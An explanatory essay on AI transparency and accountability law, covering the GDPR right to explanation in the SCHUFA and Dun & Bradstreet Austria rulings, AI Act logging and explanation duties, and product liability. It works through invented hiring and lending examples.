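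New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires city agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they have used. The city relies on the agencies to recognise their own tools, decide which ones meet the legal definition and describe them. A 2023 audit of the city's management of AI by the New York State Comptroller's office found that agencies had to report certain uses but had no citywide rules or guidance on the use itself, and that they had developed their own approaches, which were often incomplete. The annual list shows the public what agencies chose to report. To find what they left out, an auditor would have to compare it with evidence that was not compiled for the list, such as contracts, payments to vendors or the software on agency computers.

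### What published statements make possible

The best argument for documentation is that others can later use an organisation's published statements against it. If the vendor publishes that it tested its software for bias against carers, and its files later show that it did not, a regulator or customer can accuse it of making a false claim. If it had published nothing, they could only point out that the test was missing. Published hiring audits and developers' safety frameworks can serve the same purpose. Specific statements serve it better than vague ones. Anthropic's data summary is detailed enough that new evidence could prove it wrong, whereas hardly any discovery could contradict OpenAI's.

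Asking companies for information can also lead them to publish it. In the 2024 edition of the transparency index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company that had also taken part in 2023 disclosed something new. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for about half of all their points. Some of it was substantial, such as the amount of computing power used for a main model. Some companies also set up internal procedures for answering the researchers. Because no law required these disclosures, companies could withdraw them, and AI21 Labs withdrew some of its figures a year later.

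The 2025 edition produced similar results on security. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration to protect their models from theft, but earlier research found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their measures, partly because the researchers asked. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure a trend, but they do undermine the claim that any disclosure about security is too dangerous. Anthropic and Google both described their measures, although they had cited security as a reason to withhold other information.

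AI may make published documents more useful by reducing the time it takes to read them. For the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues searched public documents both by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found additional information for 13 indicators per company, but for eight it missed information that people had found. It was best at finding facts scattered across many pages and worst at reading long technical reports closely. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so experts had to check everything. With such help, a small charity or newspaper could compare what dozens of companies publish, which previously took a research team weeks.

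Better technology could also make claims about training data easier to check. The illustrator could add a faint statistical pattern to her pictures before posting them and later test whether a model had learned it, although developers might find ways to remove the pattern. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training, then provide mathematical proof that each training step used only those data. Shen and colleagues regard both methods as subjects for research. One weakness of fingerprints is that a tiny change to a file produces a completely different fingerprint, even if the content is essentially the same.

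## Explanations owed to people affected by a decision

Published documentation describes a system in general, but a rejected job applicant wants to know about the score it gave her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has given people in her position some right to that information since it began to apply in 2018.

### From an explanation to a correction

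Five things have to happen for an explanation to lead to a remedy in her case. She has to learn that software scored her CV, and someone has to give her the reasons for the score. Those reasons have to reveal something she can object to, such as a factual error or unlawful discrimination. Then a person with the power to change the result has to consider her objection. Finally, if she is right, the insurer has to reconsider her application or, if the job is no longer open, compensate her.

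If any of these steps fails, the others don't help her. An applicant who thinks a recruiter read her CV has no reason to ask about software. If the insurer tells her only that other candidates were a better match, she can't tell whether the software misread her dates of employment. Even if she gets clear reasons, she may have no case if no law stops an employer from counting a career gap against her. A reviewer who looks only at the score of 64 and the cut-off of 70 will confirm the rejection, and one who agrees with her may have no authority to reopen the application.

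Small losses at each step toward a correction add up. In an invented example, if software wrongly rejects 1,000 people and four in five get through each of five steps, only 328 of them would get a correction.

In *The principles to follow*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends telling people about a particular AI-assisted decision before making it. It also recommends giving them a capable person to contact if they want to query or contest the result.

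### Six types of explanation

The advice is from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the ICO is reviewing because of a UK data law passed in 2025. When the guidance appeared, SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, pointed out in a notice also titled *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) that it is not a statutory code. It is still a useful list of what a person might want to know.

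The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes the guidance's six types of explanation, each with a process side and an outcome side. The table applies them to the job applicant.

| Type | Process: the system in general | Outcome: her case |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the insurer makes sure it can give reasons for a score | Why her CV scored 64 |
| Responsibility | Who built, bought and runs the software | Whom to ask for a human review, and how long it takes |
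| Data | Where the training data came from and who checked them | Which facts the software took from her CV |
| Fairness | How the vendor looked for bias and reduced it | Whether similar people without a career gap scored higher |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the scores are | How far she can rely on the score of 64 |
| Impact | How the insurer monitors the effects of its screening | What the rejection means for her later applications |

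A good process explanation can show that the companies took care, but careful companies still make mistakes in individual cases. A correct account of her score, however, would not show whether anyone had tested the software properly.

The types of explanation support different challenges. With the rationale, she can argue that the reasoning was flawed, or decide that it was sound and change her next application. The data explanation could show that the software misread a two-year gap as four years. A fairness explanation might suggest that she was treated worse than others. The responsibility explanation is almost entirely about process, as the ICO acknowledges, but without it she wouldn't know where to send an objection.

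### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR places its duties mainly on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to use someone's personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least allow the person to demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

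Where Article 22 applies, Article 15 entitles the person to receive, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" and information about the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same information without being asked.

These rights would be of little use if one company could calculate a score, another could act on it, and each could refer the person to the other. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with such a case in SCHUFA, named after a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA (CJEU, 2023). She asked the agency to give her her data and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

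The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan. The CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It read "decision" this broadly partly because, if only the bank's refusal counted, the duty to provide information would fall on the bank, which generally does not have it, rather than on SCHUFA, which does.

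The job applicant has the same problem with the insurer and the vendor. Nobody who scores below 70 reaches a recruiter, so her score determines the outcome, and the GDPR's recitals list online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a solely automated decision. SCHUFA, however, was a controller in its own right. If the vendor only processes CVs on the insurer's instructions, the insurer owes her the explanation and will have to get the details from the vendor.

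An applicant who scored 75 but lost to another candidate has a weaker claim, because a recruiter chose between them. Article 22 covers only decisions made without real human involvement, and the SCHUFA ruling does not specify how heavily someone must rely on a score before the score itself counts as the decision. A company might therefore try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. If that employee almost never departs from the score, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the score still counts as the decision.

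### What the explanation must contain

After SCHUFA established who may owe an explanation, the CJEU ruled on what one must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too great a risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more.

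The agency lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", which the court found too little for her to understand her score. The judgment was final, but the agency provided nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough, so CK sued the city. There were also signs that the agency's information was wrong, because it suggested that her credit was very good.

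An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed giving CK the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also proposed giving her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU instead held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which data the agency used, and the explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the agency from explaining it. If the profile it sent to the phone company differed from the one it described to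 CK, the agency must also explain the difference.

Article 22 is the reason for these requirements. People cannot sensibly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, so the explanation has to be good enough to let them challenge the decision. The heading of the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also pairs understanding a decision with challenging it.

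A short explanation in plain language is easier to understand than a formula but harder to check. An expert could use the formula to recalculate CK's score and catch an error by the agency, but most people could do nothing with it. CK can verify some of the explanation herself, since Article 15 separately entitles her to the personal data behind the score and to the resulting credit profile. Checking the rest may take a regulator, which can demand all the information it needs from the company.

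### Trade secrets

Both credit agencies relied on trade secrecy. In EU law, a trade secret is information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. The weights in a credit score could well qualify.

Under Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. It may allow only partial disclosure, but secrecy does not justify refusing all information. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

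The procedure also protects companies, because the staff of data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy. However, weighing interests case by case is slow and requires expertise, and a company can delay explanations by sending every request to the authority.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human took part. A person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The applicant who scored 75 could use this right even though a recruiter made the final choice.

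The right has several limits:

- It covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and it excludes systems for critical infrastructure.
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions.
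- It entitles people to an explanation, but not to a human review or a correction.

The system must also count as AI, and a points table written entirely by hand may not. The GDPR, by contrast, covers automated decisions however simple the calculation.

It is unclear when the right to an explanation under Article 86 takes effect. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in that chapter, and the 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. A deployer can therefore argue that nobody can use the right before then, and an applicant would be unwise to rely on it before that date. An insurer that keeps its old software unchanged might avoid Article 86 even longer, just as it can avoid the other high-risk rules.

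The duty to notify people will also take effect late. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or assist in a decision about them. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the May 2026 agreement on the amendment also set a fixed starting date for this duty. Until then, people who can get an explanation only under Article 86 may not know they have reason to ask for one.

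### The GDPR has not changed yet

The amendment that changed the AI Act's dates did not change the GDPR's rules on explanations. A separate proposal, published by the European Commission in November 2025, would change them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the proposal Article 22 of the GDPR would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

Member states resisted this part of the plan. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that a compromise draft in April 2026 kept the prohibition but clarified the exception for contracts. An automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank could then defend automated lending more easily, because it would not have to show that only software could make the decision.

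The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*). Talks on a final text can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The proposal was still pending in mid-November, so for now Articles 15 and 22 apply as the Court interpreted them.

### A refused loan

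In the Austrian case, the CJEU said the Vienna court could, for example, accept as clear enough an explanation of how far different data about CK would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. It usually identifies the smallest change that would have reversed a decision.

Suppose a man applies for a loan from a lender that requires 520 points (all figures are invented). Every applicant starts with 400. The lender adds 5 points for every €100 of monthly income and 8 for every year at the current address, and subtracts 40 for every missed payment in the past three years.

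| Factor | His figure | Points | Change that would be enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 400 | |
| Monthly income | €2,400 | +120 | €480 more |
| Years at his address | 2 | +16 | 3 more years |
| Missed payments | 1 | −40 | None missed |
| Total | | 496 | |

He is 24 points short. To find how much any one factor would have to change, the lender divides 24 by the points per unit of that factor. The result is 4.8 units of income, or €480, and 3 years for the address. Removing the missed payment would add 40 points, more than he needs.

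The smallest of these changes isn't obvious, because euros, years and missed payments have no common unit. One solution is to divide each change by the amount by which applicants typically differ. If they typically differ by €1,000 in income, four years at an address and half a missed payment, the three changes become 0.48, 0.75 and 2. The income change is the smallest, so the lender tells him that he would have got the loan with a monthly income of €2,880.

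This statement is true and useful. He learns that he came fairly close, that income counts, and what to aim for. But it leaves out the missed payment. If that entry is a mistake, perhaps for a phone bill he paid on time, his correct score is 536 and the lender should have approved the loan. He would be more likely to notice the mistake if the lender listed all three changes, or if he asked for a copy of his data.

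Other problems would stay hidden even then. The lender might require only 490 points from people in other districts, in which case he failed because of where he lives. Points for years at an address may put recent immigrants at a disadvantage, and whether that is unlawful depends on how different groups fare and how well the lender can justify the rule. The lender might have obtained the payment records illegally. In each case, he would receive the same sentence about €2,880. A counterfactual takes the scoring rule and the threshold as given, so someone who wants to challenge either needs other evidence.

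It also doesn't guarantee the outcome of his next application. If he moves to another city for a better-paid job, he loses the 16 points for his address and needs €800 more a month instead of €480. The lender may also have changed its threshold by then.

Counterfactuals can also reveal trade secrets. If a rejected applicant learns that either €480 more in monthly income or three more years at the same address would have been enough, he can work out that the lender treats each year as equivalent to €160 of monthly income. A competitor could collect such answers from a few dozen applicants and reconstruct most of a simple scoring rule. This is a reason to let an authority decide how much detail to release, though a lender that uses such a simple rule probably has little worth copying.

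### Whether the explanation is true

The lender can trace every point in this example, but an explanation of a more complex system's decision may not match how the system reached it. A rejected applicant could then spend weeks contesting reasons that did not affect the result.

Counterfactuals partly avoid this problem, because testers can check them without knowing how the model works internally. They change the input, run the same version of the software again and see whether the result changes. In the job applicant's case, they could fill the two-year gap in her CV and change nothing else. If her score rose from 64 to 71, she missed the interview because of the gap. If it rose only to 66, the gap lowered her score but did not change the outcome.

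For this test, the testers have to fill the gap with something, and two more years as a claims handler might raise the score because of the added experience rather than because the gap is gone. They could compare several versions, including one in which she spent the two years in an unrelated job. If the software gives slightly different scores for the same CV, they also need to run each version repeatedly and compare the averages. The result would show how changing her CV affects the score, but not how the software produces it. That is enough for most challenges, since an applicant only needs to show that the gap made a difference.

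The Court requires an account of the principles "actually applied", so a plausible explanation that doesn't match the calculation fails to comply. The ICO suggests that organisations check whether a model is interpretable enough given its effect on people, and whether any additional explanation tools describe its logic accurately. If not, they could use a simpler model. That seems reasonable for loans and job applications, where a small loss of accuracy may be acceptable in exchange for reasons that people can check.

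### Whether people use these rights

Few people may ever ask for an explanation, though nobody seems to have counted. The two leading cases suggest that getting one can take years, which might put people off. The SCHUFA claimant complained to the Hessian data protection authority in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the Court ruled in December 2023, more than five years after her complaint. CK won a final judgment in 2019 and was still waiting for an adequate explanation in 2025. That dispute was over a phone contract worth €10 a month, and most people would have gone to another company instead of pursuing it.

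The rights still have value even though people rarely use them. The CJEU pointed out in SCHUFA that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, and that a company can break it even if the person affected never invokes it. An authority can therefore act without waiting for a complaint. A ruling won by one person also applies to every other company that produces similar scores.

A small number of requests can expose a common fault. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people and only ten ask why. If the same error affected one refusal in five, there is an 89% chance that it affected at least one of the ten. If it affected one refusal in a hundred, the chance is only about 10%. These figures assume that the ten are typical, although people who suspect a mistake are probably more likely to ask. Even so, individual requests are a poor way to find rare errors, and they help only if the explanation reveals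 the fault.

People can increase their chances by acting together. Muna Turki (2026) reports in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage that Uber drivers have used GDPR data requests to defend their rights as workers. Drivers can compare answers and notice a pattern that none of them could see alone, and a union can pay for a lawyer. The same article describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken employees' data protection rights.

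One planned change, in the member states' October position, would simplify how organisations deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Council of the EU's April draft had connected excessive requests with "abusive intention". If that phrase came to include a driver who asks for his data mainly to win a pay dispute, employers could refuse some of the requests most likely to lead to a correction.

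## Records, evidence and liability

An explanation given months after a decision depends on records made at the time. Suppose the applicant was rejected in March and complains in September, after the vendor has updated its software twice. The vendor runs her CV again and gets a score of 73. Unless someone kept the March version, the vendor can explain only how the September software scored her, and nobody can tell whether an update corrected a mistake or changed how much career gaps count.

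The computer scientist Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) sets a demanding standard for such records, which should establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines traceability more practically, as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, and to link the result to the people responsible.

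The related idea of reviewability comes from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A judge reviewing an official's decision asks whether the official considered all the relevant facts, ignored irrelevant ones and avoided even the appearance of bias, but not usually whether the result was right. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) apply this approach to software. A reviewer could examine which factors the designers selected, what data they used and what information went into a particular decision, mostly without needing to understand the model's inner workings. They want to review private companies' decisions in the same way, without holding the companies to the legal standards for public bodies.

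### What to record at each stage

Often the information is missing because nobody thought to write it down, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". They propose going through the stages of a system's life in advance and deciding who may later have to account for each one, and to whom. The table follows their stages and gives a question that the applicant could answer with each kind of record.

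| Stage | What to record | Her question |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Purpose, impact assessments, supplier contracts | Did anyone at the insurer raise the risk to carers? |
| Data | Sources, cleaning, labels, treatment of missing values | What did the vendor count as a good claims handler? |
| Training | Methods tried and dropped, settings, versions | Could someone rebuild the version that scored her? |
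| Testing | Results, measures of fairness, who approved the release | Did the vendor test CVs with career gaps? |
| Deployment | Cut-off, updates, staff training | Who chose 70, and when? |
| Each decision | Input, output, time, version, errors | Did the software read her dates correctly? |
| Human intervention | Who saw what, what they changed and why | Did a recruiter ever open her CV? |
| Afterwards | Complaints, audits, corrections, access to the records | Had other carers complained? |

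The testing records need to show reviewers which definition of fairness the developers chose and why, not only that the software passed a fairness test. In an American dispute over software that predicted reoffending, critics found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated medium or high risk. The developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both claims were correct, but in practice no system can satisfy both definitions of fairness at once.

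Records of individual decisions should show what people did, because practice often differs from the manual. If the insurer's manual requires recruiters to read every tenth rejected CV, only a log of opened files can show whether they do.

Partial records can also mislead investigators about who was at fault. If the insurer logs every change a recruiter makes but the vendor doesn't log the software's reading errors, an investigator will find mostly human mistakes, and the recruiter could take the blame for the software's failures.

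### Logs and technical files under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and let the provider and deployer monitor how it works. The listed purposes do not include helping an affected person challenge a decision.

The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. There is no such list for hiring software, and the Act doesn't expressly require its logs to include the score, the cut-off or the CV as the software read it.

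Technical standards may fill this gap, and European and international bodies have been drafting two on logging. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide whose examples include software for promoting employees. For this software, the guide suggests recording who took each action and when, the candidates' profiles, their scores, the assessors' comments, the final decision and its justification. The software could also raise an alert if, say, it often recommended candidates of one gender. A log like this would answer most of the applicant's questions about her case.

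Providers and deployers must each keep whatever automatic logs they control, and how long is appropriate depends on what the system is for. The minimum is six months unless other law provides otherwise, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out for deployers. If the vendor runs the software on its own servers, the insurer may have no logs to keep. If the vendor sends each CV to another company's language model, these duties don't cover that company's logs, because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the screening software.

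Six months is short compared with the time disputes take. The woman who challenged the credit agency SCHUFA waited more than five years for the Court of Justice's ruling. An applicant who learns in August that software rejected her in January may find that both companies have already deleted the logs, which is lawful unless a court decides that the appropriate period for hiring is longer. AESIA advises companies not to destroy records involved in legal proceedings, but that helps only if proceedings start before the records are deleted.

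The technical file lasts much longer. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 18*, the provider must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. Its contents, listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, include:

- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them;
- the origin of the training data and how the provider selected and cleaned them;
- any pre-trained systems from other companies, and how the provider used or modified them;
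- test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible;
- relevant changes during the system's life.

Smaller companies may provide this information on a simplified form, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. The file is for the authorities and the bodies that certify products, so Article 11 gives the applicant no right to read it. Signed test reports could matter to her, though, because a regulator can learn from them whom to question. After a year, a regulator might know in detail how the vendor designed the software but have no log of how it handled her application.

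### Making the duty testable

When a company must keep "appropriate" records, people can dispute whether it has complied. An engineering standard, IEEE 7001, offers a way to make the question more precise. *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft of the standard, presents transparency as measurable and testable. Different people need different things from a system, so the standard has separate scales for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale has five levels, from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. A system that gives users clear explanations but keeps no logs could score well on the scale for users and badly on the one for investigators.

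A regulator could write a similar scale for hiring software. This one is invented, and each level includes those below it:

1. The vendor can produce the score and the time of the decision.
2. It can also identify the software version and the cut-off.
3. It can show the CV as the software read it.
4. It can run the same version again and get the same score.
5. An independent expert can do this without the vendor's help, using records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

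An inspector could then choose 20 old rejections at random and ask for the records. If the law required level 4 and the vendor could reproduce only 12 of the scores, it would fail, and nobody would need to debate what "appropriate" means. The inspector should choose the cases, because a vendor would pick well-documented ones.

The standard appeared in March 2022, and the AI Act does not require companies to use it. *IEEE P7001* illustrates the levels with fictional systems, so it can show that the scales are usable but not that they lead to better investigations. A high level also doesn't mean a system is fair, since software that deducts 50 points from every carer could reach level 5.

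### One rejection, three companies

Record-keeping becomes harder when several companies contribute to one decision. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) reviewed research on AI hiring systems and three sets of rules that govern them. They argue that discrimination can arise from how components interact, even if each seems fair when tested alone.

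The applicant's case can show how (all the figures are invented). The vendor's software uses another company's language model to extract dates from CVs. Without her career gap, she would score 82. Last year, the model correctly read the gap as two years, the vendor deducted 2 points for every six months, and the insurer's cut-off was 60. She would have scored 74 and passed easily. Then each company made one change:

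- The model maker released an update that reads her gap as three years.
- The vendor raised the deduction from 2 points to 3.
- The insurer raised its cut-off from 60 to 70.

| Changes in force | Her score | Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 60 | Pass |
| Model update only | 70 | 60 | Pass |
| Vendor's deduction only | 70 | 60 | Pass |
| Insurer's cut-off only | 74 | 70 | Pass |
| Model update and deduction | 64 | 60 | Pass |
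| Model update and cut-off | 70 | 70 | Pass |
| Deduction and cut-off | 70 | 70 | Pass |
| All three | 64 | 70 | Fail |

Each company can truthfully say that its change would not have led to her rejection without the other two. Testing any one change, or any two together, would have found nothing wrong in her case.

To discover what happened, an investigator would need records from all three companies.

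| Company | What it probably has | What it probably can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Version history, its own test results | The deduction, the cut-off, her rejection |
| Vendor | Her score, the history of its deductions | Why the model read three years, whether a recruiter intervened |
| Insurer | Her CV, the cut-off, the rejection email | The dates the model extracted, the deduction |

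The gaps could be worse. The vendor may store the final score but not the dates behind it, and may have used whatever version of the model was current without recording which. If the model maker has since withdrawn that version, nobody can repeat the reading. Sharma and Molamohammadi warn that vendors may not retain old models and employers may not log their settings. A company may then be unable to help even if it wants to.

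Contracts can also block access. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who asked how a computer had calculated rental subsidies and was refused the information because the system was a supplier's intellectual property. They advise organisations buying a system to secure the right to audit the supplier or to compel it to provide information.

Finding the cause would not necessarily get it fixed, because the insurer can lower its cut-off but can't change the deduction or the model, and the vendor can't change the cut-off. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend contracts that state who must correct which kind of fault, how quickly and at whose expense. They also want companies to log, for each decision, the software version, the settings and cut-off, the timing of updates and any manual changes.

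They also argue that no single company could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all of them cooperated fully. That seems too pessimistic if cooperation includes sharing records. Someone with all three histories could work out the table of changes above in an afternoon. Real models are far more complicated than a fixed deduction, but an investigator could still rerun the CV with one component changed at a time, as long as the old versions exist. The paper reviews literature and law and does not measure how often companies have the necessary records, but it makes a convincing case that nobody has a duty to put them together.

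### When several AI agents act together

A company might replace the screening software with a group of AI agents. One could read the CV, another check the dates, a third rank the candidates and a fourth write the rejection emails. The company would need to log the messages between agents as well as their final outputs, because a mistake might lie in a message. If the reading agent passed on "gap: three years (uncertain)" and the ranking agent ignored "uncertain", only a record of that message would reveal the error.

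Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people who build and use multi-agent AI systems at one large technology company. The interviewees disagreed about what transparency means. Some wanted users to know what a system can't do, while others wanted developers to see its inner workings so they could find bugs. One called for audit logs that would let both developers and users follow the agents' communication step by step. Interviews with a small group at one company can't show what the industry does, but notably, people who build these systems were still asking for basic records.

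Each additional step also adds a chance of losing part of the record. If a decision passes through ten steps, and each independently has a 95% chance of being fully recorded, the chance that the whole decision is fully recorded is about 60%. Rerunning the process may not recover the missing records, since agents can respond differently to the same input.

Agents also make it less obvious who authorised an action. A US government security standard, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), calls for systems that let people trace security-relevant actions to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". For the hiring agents, that would mean recording which company's instructions each one followed and who gave it permission to send rejections. *From Traceability to Justifiability*, which concerns agents that write software, adds that a trace can show where an action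 originated without establishing whether it was justified.

### How liability law gives records force

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive gives companies a much stronger reason to keep good records, because they may lose a lawsuit without them. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

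The manufacturer usually has the evidence, a difficulty that Articles 9 and 10 address. For example, a man with diabetes uses a new pump whose AI software sets his insulin dose. One night he receives far too much, faints and breaks his wrist.

1. He gives the court enough facts to make his claim plausible, such as the hospital's blood tests and the amount of insulin missing from the pump.
2. He asks the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the pump's dosing log and software version. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protects trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
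3. If the log shows that the software misread a sensor, he can use it to prove a defect. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has, the court must presume that the pump was defective.
4. He still has to prove his injury and its cause. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided he shows that what he can't prove is likely.
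5. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by proving that he had set the dose himself.

A manufacturer therefore gains little by hiding an incriminating log and can use a favourable one as a defence. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, but the directive's recitals address one situation in which there is no log. If the law requires a product to be able to log its operation and it can't, the court should presume a defect. This presumption could strengthen Article 12 of the AI Act, although that article does not apply to AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028.

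A manufacturer that kept a log for six months and then deleted it is in a better position. Injured people generally have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so a manufacturer may lawfully delete a log long before anyone sues. The court could still help the man if the pump's complexity made his case too hard to prove, but he would have to show that a defect was likely, and he would have to do so without the most useful evidence.

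The directive also makes it easier to claim when several companies are involved. The man has to show that the finished pump was defective, but not which supplier's component failed. If more than one company is liable, he can claim the full amount from any of them. The companies can then dispute how to split the cost, and the one with the best records has an advantage.

### What the directive leaves out

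None of this would help the rejected applicant. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. If she became clinically depressed after the rejection, that would count as harm, but she would also have to persuade a court that an unfair score made the software unsafe.

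Only individuals can claim for their own losses, so an insurer that lost money because faulty software rejected its best candidates could not use the directive either. Defendants are mainly manufacturers, importers and other suppliers of products. A company that merely uses software is not liable under the directive for using it badly.

In September 2022, the European Commission had proposed a second law for cases like the applicant's. The AI Liability Directive would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, including discrimination claims where national law allowed compensation. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose or preserve evidence, in some cases before the injured person had sued. If a defendant disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions, the court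 would also have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output.

Under the proposed law, the applicant could have asked a court early on to stop the vendor deleting her log. She would still have had to show that she had suffered a loss that national law recognises, and the companies could have rebutted the presumptions. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. As a result, the EU has a specific rule about withheld evidence for claims over physical injuries such as a broken wrist, but none for claims over a lost job interview.

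If a rejected job applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, EU equality law can shift the burden of proof to the employer. Since women more often take time off to care for relatives, a penalty for career gaps could amount to indirect sex discrimination. In a 2012 case brought by Galina Meister, a software developer whom a German company had twice rejected, the Court of Justice held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else. But a national court could count the company's refusal to give her any information as one factor suggesting discrimination. Such a factor is weaker than a presumption, and an AI vendor's silence may not count because the vendor is not the employer.

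### Cost, privacy and collecting too much

Companies object that detailed logs are expensive. For text, storage is a small part of the cost. A vendor that scores 100,000 CVs a year and keeps 200 kilobytes for each, including the extracted dates, the score and the version, needs 20 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Keeping old versions of a model in working order costs more, and so does the staff time needed to record reasons and answer requests. Cobbe and colleagues agree that recording everything is often impractical. They propose that companies record what the likely reviewers need, in enough detail for the purpose and in a form those reviewers can understand.

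This also partly answers the objection that too many records hide the truth. A company that gives a court ten million lines of raw log has disclosed its records without explaining them. The power under Article 9 to demand an easily understandable presentation should help, but someone has to design the log so that a person can find a single decision in it.

Privacy is a harder problem. A log that could help the applicant would contain her CV, her score and perhaps the fact that she cared for her sick father. The company would hold similar files on thousands of people who never complain, and these could interest hackers, the police or a future employer. Cobbe and colleagues recommend encryption, limits on access and a record of everyone who looks at the files. A company could also delete names and contact details early and keep the scores for longer. But once it deletes the CVs, nobody can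 run them through the system again, so protecting privacy can make it harder to investigate complaints. A fixed retention period that gives people time to complain, with an extension for disputed cases, seems better than keeping everything for ten years or deleting it after six months.

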